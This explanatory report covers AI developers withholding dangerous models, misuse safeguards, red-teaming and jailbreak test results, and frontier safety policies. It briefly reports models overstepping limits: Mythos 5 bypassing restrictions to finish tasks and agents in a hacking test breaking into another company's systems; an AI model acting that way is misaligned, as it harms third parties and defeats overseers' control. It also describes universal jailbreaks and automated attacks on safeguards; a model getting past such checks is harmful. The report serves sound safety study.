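# Keeping dangerous AI models internal when safeguards fail to block misuse

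## What does it mean to keep an AI model internal?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models that can write software, answer research questions and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. They sell access to most of these models. But a model that finds security flaws for a program's maintainers will also find them for attackers, and a model that helps a biologist design a treatment may help someone else design a weapon. Misuse is harm that a person causes with a model's help, and a safeguard is any measure meant to stop the model from giving that help. If a developer decides that its safeguards would not prevent misuse, it can keep the model for its own staff or give access only to a few outsiders it has vetted.

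Internal deployment means use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the model ever reaches customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must already be doing useful work, which excludes a model still under construction. Definitions differ on whether any outsiders may have access. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, cites two of them. Meta counts only models that are limited to its own personnel, whereas the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also counts models that a few outside experts can use. Meta's definition draws the clearer line, because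 giving outsiders access involves choosing and vetting them, and this is already called restricted access.

### From a research team to published weights

A trained model consists of learned numbers, called weights, stored in a file that the developer guards. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. As long as the file stays on machines the developer controls or rents, users can only send requests and get answers, and the developer can cut off their access.

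At its narrowest, internal access covers only the research team that trains and tests the model. Company-wide deployment extends access to engineers, lawyers and the company's own automated systems. In both cases the company can end access by changing a permission, though this presumably gets harder once daily work depends on the model. Employees also tend to get more access than customers. According to Kwon and Casper, employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, and the model may be able to edit the company's code or start training runs.

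Under restricted access, a developer lets outsiders it has selected and vetted use a model that is unreleased or less guarded than the public version, and it can withdraw their access. Anthropic runs such a scheme, Project Glasswing, for organisations that defend critical software. It began in April 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Access can also be indirect. Any of Anthropic's enterprise customers can have their code scanned by a restricted model through a product called Claude Security, without joining the vetting programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

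General release opens a model to anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface. The developer can still withdraw the model quickly, but users keep whatever they have already made with it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models it had launched three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer and did not restore general access until 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

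Publishing a model's weights is the one step a developer cannot reverse. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware, and taking down the download page doesn't remove existing copies. Safeguards that ran on the developer's servers don't protect those copies. Refusals trained into the model remain, but whoever downloads it can train them out, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

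### The layers around a released model

Developers do not rely on any one safeguard, so they combine several, an approach Anthropic calls defence in depth. Some developers start before the model is trained, by filtering dangerous material out of the training text. Filtering has limits because much of the same biology underlies both vaccines and pathogens.

The next safeguard is training the model to refuse. Once a model has learned from its training text, developers train it further on examples of declined requests and reward the answers that human raters or another model prefer. This changes how the model responds but doesn't remove what it learned earlier. A jailbreak is an input that draws on that remaining knowledge by getting the model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The Frontier Model Forum notes that correcting for jailbreaks can also make models refuse legitimate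 requests, such as medical questions.

A classifier is a separate program that reads a model's prompts, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a published report on the models' abilities, tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage screen for hacking. A probe, which is a small classifier that uses little compute, checks the model's internal activity on all traffic. Whatever it flags goes to a language model that Anthropic trained for the purpose, and the two results together determine whether the conversation stops. The language model uses more compute, but it runs only on the small part of the traffic that the probe flags.

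Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, and the developer chooses the balance between these errors. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, reasoning that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary will mostly unlock harmless things. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of forbidden requests, and thinks people will likely find some eventually.

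Account checks screen users rather than their requests. The Frontier Model Forum lists identity verification, obstacles to opening several accounts, and alerts for access from unexpected places. A developer that knows who its users are can also apply different safeguards to different users.

Developers can also review traffic after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it can find attacks spread over many requests, which checking any single exchange would miss. This review is slow when humans do it, and many customers don't want their conversations kept at all.

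Only the safeguards added by training are in a released model's weights. The developer runs the others outside the model and can tighten them, loosen them, or lift them for a chosen customer without retraining.

### One model under two names

Anthropic used that freedom on 9 June 2026, when it launched a single new model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners in Project Glasswing. According to the system card, the two share the same weights, and Fable 5 differs by its additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the programming interface get a refusal unless they have opted in to the substitute. Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than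 5% of sessions at launch, and that in the others Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

The ExploitBench benchmark gives some idea of how much the extra layer helps. It presents a model with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 markers of progress towards a full attack the model reaches. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 markers and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. That conclusion holds as long as the classifiers work, and ExploitBench measures skill at attacking software, not skill at getting past a classifier.

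Anthropic was less sure about biology. Its policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which it must apply stronger safeguards. The company treats the model as having passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It still put most biology requests to Fable 5 behind a classifier.

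The safeguards removed from Mythos 5 depend on who is using it. Glasswing partners got it with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber ones still in place. The names describe permissions, and the same weights can be offered with different sets of permissions.

A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, so the weights themselves lack refusals. Anthropic used an early one to test how far the new model could help with biological weapons, and Kwon and Casper write that companies often use such versions for internal research. Because this version has the fewest safeguards against harmful requests, developers have strong reason to keep it internal.

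Anthropic has continued to release Fable and Mythos as a pair. Its *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again describes their weights as identical. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on the same terms, with Fable available to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. The safeguards also keep changing. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

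### Misuse, theft and the model's own actions

Keeping a model internal addresses misuse directly, because outsiders who cannot send the model a prompt cannot jailbreak it. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could still use an internal system to cause harm. However, a company knows its employees far better than it knows its customers.

Computer security protects a model's weights from theft, and a decision not to release the model adds little to that protection. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without classifiers, account checks or review, whether or not the developer has released it. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The company did not think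 such states were prioritizing the attempt.

The third danger is misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intends. It requires no malicious user or thief, and a misaligned model can do damage wherever people use it, including inside the developer's own company. While staff tried out Mythos 5 before its release, Anthropic's monitoring caught the model bypassing restrictions to finish its tasks, about as often as Mythos Preview. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. In June the company rated the risk of serious harm from its models' misaligned actions as very low. In September it raised the rating to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

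Release does matter somewhat here. Because Fable 5 was open to all, Anthropic had to consider two routes to harm that it had not needed to consider for Mythos Preview, in which a model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions inside governments. Anthropic is also much less able to monitor use by third parties than use by its own staff. Keeping a model internal closes those two routes, but the model could still cause harm through the developer's own code, experiments and training runs, where it is likely to have the most freedom.

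### When a stage becomes the end point

Nearly every publicly released model is first kept internal, normally for weeks or months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff apparently worked with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before launch, and OpenAI's staff apparently did the same with GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its staff several unfinished versions of Opus 4.6 during late training, and a growing number of them used the model. This period is partly a test, and some of the evidence in a system card about how a model behaves comes from employees who were already working with it.

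A company that holds a model back keeps it in internal use, a stage the model would have gone through anyway before release. Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that a growing number of systems would stay internal for their whole service life, though not mainly because of danger to the public. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research gains on competitors who cannot use it. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a model is internal because it is too dangerous to release or because it is too valuable to share. Internal models, as Kwon and Casper observe, generate none of the user reports, independent research and press coverage that released models do. The public learns only what the company chooses to disclose about them.

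## How do developers find out that safeguards do not stop misuse?

Developers find out mainly by red-teaming, which means attacking their own safeguards before release and asking outsiders to do the same. A red-teamer poses as a malicious user, tries to get help that the model should refuse, and reports what works so the developer can fix it.

When a model fails to produce working ransomware, a useful test has to show whether its safeguards stopped it or it lacked the ability. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that its older, weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers too weak to help an attacker, so OpenAI runs jailbroken models through hacking benchmarks to measure how much of their ability remains.

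A single working jailbreak proves that safeguards can fail, but a month of testing without one is much weaker evidence that they work, because those testers may just have run out of time.

### Expert red-teamers

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems that came out six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to make the first system answer questions about biological misuse. The second took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. But the institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model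 without safeguards.

That 40-fold gain applies to biology, which companies defend more heavily than most subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red-teaming, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. Smarter models weren't much harder to break in a public attack competition, where scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. Davies credits the improvement to companies' spending on specific defences, such as separate classifiers.

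He also calls hours of expert work a "pretty rough metric", and the institute's later tests support this view. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. GPT-5.5 went on general release without the institute's confirmation that the fix worked. OpenAI described the safeguards as its strongest to date.

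The institute tested the next model, GPT-5.6, in several rounds. OpenAI let the institute's testers read the conversation monitor's reasoning, see the exact wording of the policy, and learn immediately what the classifiers had flagged, none of which real attackers can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and that the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch. The institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

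The privileged access makes those hours a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. But the weaknesses are still real, and an outsider has months to look for them, while the institute had weeks at most.

Fable 5 held up better against the institute's testers. Within a few hours they could get it to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute called these interim results from a compressed testing window and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

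Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the same launch safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. The two results are consistent because developers can prepare for published jailbreaks. Blocking all 30 is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a skilled team that invents its own.

Anthropic fitted the launch safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 so that Trajectory Labs, a private firm, could test them. The firm spent five days adapting an earlier attack to the safeguards, then got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It spent roughly five more days on an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute had introduced in February and described as able to break the best-defended systems. This method produced some answers to single questions but no universal jailbreak.

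Government testers have no product to sell and see models from several companies, so they can compare those models in a way no developer can. But their work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary. They test what a company gives them, for as long as the release schedule allows. The public often reads their findings in a few paragraphs of the company's system card.

### Automated attacks and bug bounties

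Experts are scarce, so developers also build programs that attack their models. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known software flaws. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks and the ordinary model solved 83.6%, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. That figure fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

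The zero applies to one attack. The UK institute's testers kept finding others in the same model.

Anthropic built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it up to 400 turns per attempt. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their standard safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%. Anthropic does not think that 5% is a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses.

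Automated attacks are useful mainly because a developer can repeat them on every new version of a model. When OpenAI retested old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it found no important ones that had started working again. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that searches for new methods found more jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop attacks on software. OpenAI put mitigations in place and is still testing them. Four private firms that attacked Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Either the new jailbreaks did not meet those criteria, or the firms missed them.

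A bug bounty pays members of the public for working jailbreaks, which brings in ideas from people a company wouldn't think to hire. Anthropic ran one for Fable 5's hacking safeguards with the security firm Gray Swan. By 5 June 2026, the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to about 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single easier task. A private contest received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

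The test conditions favoured the defence more than real life would. Participants in the public contest attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Nobody could use the programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. Anthropic also notes that identity checks and a short schedule reduced the number of private attempts. Developers also cannot learn from a bounty how many people find a jailbreak and would rather use it than collect the reward.

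### What does a 91.5% refusal rate mean?

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. The prompts came from attacking programs that OpenAI had instructed to beat its earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style.

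Suppose an attacker tries ten times against Astra, and each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. For Sol, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.59¹⁰, or more than 99%. OpenAI's 95% confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, which gives a ten-attempt chance of between 44% and 71%. With fifty attempts, Astra's figure rises to about 99%.

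Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that at least one succeeds. The 8.5% is an average over many prompts. If a few of them work every time and the rest never do, somebody who repeats one prompt ten times still has only an 8.5% chance. But a skilled attacker changes his approach after each refusal, so his tenth attempt is likely to be better than his first. Once an approach works, he can reuse it or share it, and anyone he shares it with may have a close to 100% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

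A second OpenAI test comes closer to this. An attacking program adjusts its approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test.

Both tests also leave out the classifiers used with the released model. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of high-risk hacking material. If Sol's refusals and the monitor failed independently, 41% of jailbreak attempts would get past the refusals and 19.4% of those would get past the monitor, so about 8% would get past both. This estimate is rough because the two test sets differ, and it is probably too low because a good jailbreak gets past both layers at once, as the UK institute's did.

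Account bans can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Without them, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of getting the account banned (an invented figure). If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and *b* is the chance of a ban after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)). For Astra, this is about 32%, however long the attacker keeps trying. With five accounts, the chance rises to about 85%, so the effectiveness of bans depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

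Short of banning an account, OpenAI can watch it more closely, limit its access to hacking and biology help, or switch it to a stricter setting in which Astra refuses most requests that could help with either attack or defence. The stricter setting lowers *p* for the people who are trying hardest.

OpenAI argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each turn faces exponentially growing effort. If each step has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten steps without a refusal is about one in 50 billion. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same input works at every step, which is why developers treat universal jailbreaks much more seriously than one-off ones.

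### Blocking legitimate work

Setting a classifier to block more readily stops more attackers but also blocks more innocent users. Reducing both missed attacks and wrongful blocks requires a better classifier.

SecureBio tested OpenAI's biology safeguards and found that Astra's refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If 100 out of 100,000 biology requests were harmful, a ratio chosen only for illustration, Astra would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than Sol and about 3,700 more harmless ones. SecureBio's harmless requests may resemble harmful ones more than everyday biology questions do, in which case the safeguards would refuse fewer harmless requests in everyday use. But when harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate means that most of the requests the safeguards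 refuse are harmless.

The overlap is worse in hacking, because defenders do much of what attackers do. A security engineer who suspects a flaw often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. When OpenAI tested Astra on defensive tasks of this kind, it completed 2.4% of them under the default safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a less restricted setting for defenders OpenAI has vetted. So the default safeguards block nearly all of this work, whoever asks for it. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt jobs with no obvious connection to security, particularly when the model runs for a long time.

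Published figures may not show how often safeguards block harmless requests. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects in a test run through the programming interface. But Anthropic ran the test with diversion to an older model turned on, so a question that a classifier diverted presumably didn't count as refused if the older model answered it. Anthropic also reported that its classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure is a ceiling on the disruption, not a measure of false alarms, because it includes correct blocks. The affected sessions are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since someone who maintains a web browser may see several blocks in a day while a novelist may never see one.

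Developers loosen filters once they have better ones. Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, even though the company had kept a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards still fired more readily than those on Claude Opus 5, a less guarded model.

### How much failure justifies holding a model back?

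The UK institute had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, so a rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would have kept them all off the market. Developers therefore judge safeguards by how much effort a jailbreak takes. Anthropic expected Fable 5's hacking classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promised to respond quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Whether the classifiers met that standard depends on what counts as a jailbreak. The institute got answers to single questions within hours, but after more than two days it had not found a reliable way to get the model through a long task.

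OpenAI has accepted weaker results. It released GPT-5.6 after the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round, many of them within hours. The company reasoned that attackers would still have to get past other barriers, and that broad access would help defenders more because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It also tightened the filters so that they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. For Astra, which is far better at attacking software, OpenAI delayed parts of development and the release by several weeks to strengthen and test its protections. The release of GPT-5.5 is the hardest to reconcile with caution. OpenAI sold it to everyone after a jailbreak that took six hours to develop and a fix that had not been confirmed, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview, which the institute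 rated about equally good at hacking, to a small group.

Governments may use a different standard from developers for deciding that safeguards have failed. The Decoder attributes the two-week US ban on Fable 5 in June to a jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests involved, but the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have one, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic already grades them by severity and reported no evidence of a "critical" one for Fable 5.1. Until companies share a scale, outsiders can't compare that statement with a rival's.

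Developers can't judge safeguards only by how many hours a jailbreak takes, because the same jailbreak is more dangerous on some models than on others. If it only unlocks help that people can already get from an unguarded public model, withholding the new model prevents little misuse. If it unlocks something new, the decision should depend mainly on how much damage the first successful attacker could do before anyone responds. The UK institute argues that safeguards which eventually fail are still worth having, since they delay misuse and give defenders time to prepare. Defenders can use that time to fix software that hackers might attack, but it is much harder to see what they could do in a few weeks against a new pathogen. A jailbreak that takes experts seven hours might therefore be tolerable in a model that finds ordinary software bugs, but a good reason to withhold one that could guide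 a novice through making a biological weapon.

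## When do companies' own rules require a model to be held back?

Most large developers have published rules on what they will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies adopted these policies voluntarily, though California law now requires the largest developers to publish one.

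The policies mostly work the same way. A company picks a kind of harm, such as a biological attack, and sets a capability threshold for an ability that would make that harm much more likely. If tests show that a new model has the ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it releases the model or continues developing it, depending on the policy. Only the conditions on development cover a model that customers will never see. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had both, while xAI had conditions only for halting a release.

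### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which appears to be the latest, covers risks of severe harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

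OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical weapon. The model is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish when connected to laboratory equipment. In self-improvement, a model is High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It is Critical if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

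| Category | High: before release | High: inside the company | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls | Halt development until OpenAI has set a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Same |
| AI self-improvement | No further safeguards listed | Security controls | Same |

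OpenAI's staff can work with a model rated High for biology before the company has any safeguards against its misuse, provided the security controls are in place. The rules are stricter for hacking because a model that hacks well and can act for long periods without direction might get past the monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk.

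Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard it does not quantify. It lists three kinds of argument that would count: that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring catches them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access can be trusted not to cause it. OpenAI could therefore meet the standard by restricting access to trusted users, even if its refusals and classifiers keep failing.

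The High rule did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking. OpenAI released the model after government testers found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. An earlier forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had complained that version 2 of the framework was too vague about the level of assurance to be much of a commitment. The release supports that complaint because, although OpenAI had reasons for it, it is hard to say what test result would have required the company to hold the model back.

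OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to hold a model back. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has to agree to it.

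### The first Critical model

A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

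On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The published evidence covers only a few systems, whereas the zero-day condition refers to "many", so OpenAI seems to have given Astra the rating out of caution.

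The company had meanwhile revised its safety controls. In July, agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This happened during testing, so a rule about releases could not have prevented it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, set stricter requirements for work inside the company:

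- Jobs that run code written by a model need stronger isolation. Work with Astra or with specialised hacking models must meet the strictest security level, and OpenAI paused whatever did not.
- Automated monitors cover all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) For Astra, the monitors cover every use with tools.
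- If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

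OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, and in April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under the new controls while larger runs waited. It could argue that it followed its rule because the August controls were the missing standard, and Astra work that failed to meet them did stop. But that would mean the company wrote the standard after it had the model, and a framework is supposed to set the standard beforehand.

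### Anthropic's move from limits to reports

Anthropic used to have a rule that applied even to models it never released. Under the 2025 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model that had crossed a threshold only once it had the matching safeguards. If it could not put them in place immediately, it had to promptly reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

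Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February and at version 3.4 since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including classifiers, access controls and bug bounties. It recommends that the industry meet a more demanding standard by making a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it.

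Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet. If a model could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second case, it must contain the risk at least as well as they have.

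The four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover known biological and chemical weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers hacking, so the policy would not have required Anthropic to limit Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that defend critical software. The company chose to do so, and the policy allows it to be more cautious than it requires.

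Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old limits. Each report describes what the models can do, the safeguards on them and the risk that remains, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic (2026) says it rewrote the policy partly to make its decisions more transparent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models posing similar risks anyway.

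At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full text of a report, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, current at the end of 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It has separate levels for misuse, models that speed up AI research, and misalignment. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

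Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. A model reached that threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack that Meta had described in advance. The high and moderate levels depended on how much a model helped towards such an attack. Meta's policy also set conditions for halting a release. The policy covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, so it would not have required Meta to hold back a model that was dangerous because it sped up AI research or acted against its operators.

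xAI's framework covered malicious use and loss of control, and METR notes that it relied on numerical benchmark scores far more than most others. A score is easier for outsiders to check than a phrase like "meaningful help". It is only as good as the benchmark, though, and a model can pass while being dangerous in some way the questions don't cover.

### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

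A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, and it knows better than anyone which threshold its next model is about to reach. Anthropic's biological thresholds show why this is a worry. For known weapons, the threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them, and Anthropic already treats its models as past it. For more advanced work, the threshold in the 2025 policy was whether a model could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, for instance by designing new weapons.

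Since 26 May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has depended on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to take a weapon from design to release without recruiting a specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field. The weapon must also be able to do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

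The new test is harder to meet because a model must be able to replace a team's expert, and a model could save the team months of work without doing so. But the test is also wider in one way, since the team need not belong to a state. Anthropic (2026) explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks after the revision took effect, the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had judged to fall short of the novel-weapons threshold.

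The rewording looks badly timed, but it may not have changed much for Fable 5. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to a wider range of biology, and Anthropic put most biology requests to Fable 5 behind a classifier anyway.

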